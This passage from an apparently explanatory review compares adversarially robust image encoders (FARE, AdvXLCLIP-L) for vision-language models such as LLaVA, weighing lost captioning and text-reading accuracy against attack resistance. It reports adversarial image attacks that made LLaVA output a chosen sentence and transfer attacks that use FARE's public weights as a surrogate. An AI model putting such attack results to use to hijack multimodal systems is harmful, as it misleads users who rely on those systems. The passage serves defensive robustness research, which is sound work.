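| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 25.9 | 39.0 |

FARE lowers the caption score by about an eighth and the score for reading text by more than a quarter. AdvXLCLIP-L, which is the same size as CLIP L/14, lowers these scores much less and resists attacks better, but it needs adversarial training on web-scale data.

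Malik and colleagues conclude that image-text training matters more than scale. The robust ImageNet classifier is weak evidence for this because it is also much smaller. A better comparison is between the H-size encoders with and without the ImageNet stage. Adding that stage lowered the score for reading text from 42.3 to 21.0 and the COCO caption score from 122.7 to 106.3. Training on class labels evidently made the encoder lose image content that it had learned to represent from captions.

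Accuracy falls more on unusual images. Schlarmann and colleagues had CLIP label pictures from 13 datasets without further training. Average accuracy fell from 73.1% to 67.0% with FARE trained at a budget of 2, and to 61.1% at a budget of 4. On satellite images, it fell from 62.6% to 18.3% at a budget of 4. LLaVA also made more mistakes about which objects were present.

Robust encoders also perform poorly on low-contrast images. When Malik and colleagues increased the severity of contrast reduction from the lowest to the highest of five levels, the caption score fell by 31% with CLIP, 94% with FARE and 95% with AdvXLCLIP-L. Low contrast probably shrinks the differences between pixels to a size that adversarial training has made the encoder ignore.

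A developer cannot avoid these drawbacks by using CLIP and a robust encoder side by side. A LLaVA with both CLIP and AdvXL-G wrote captions as well as one with CLIP alone. But a simpler attack at a budget of 8 reduced the combined model's COCO score to 10.9, compared with 75.6 for the model with AdvXL-G alone.

When Schlarmann and colleagues attacked LLaVA with full access to the model and a budget of 4, they made it output a chosen sentence in all 150 attempts with CLIP as its encoder and in none with FARE trained at that budget. But Malik and colleagues found that such attacks largely succeeded against FARE at a budget of 8.

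How well adversarial training protects an encoder against attackers without access to the system depends on which surrogate they choose. Perturbations made with ordinary CLIP left the FARE system's caption score at 114.1. But FARE's weights are public, and an attacker who guessed that the developer had used them could lower the score to 19.1.
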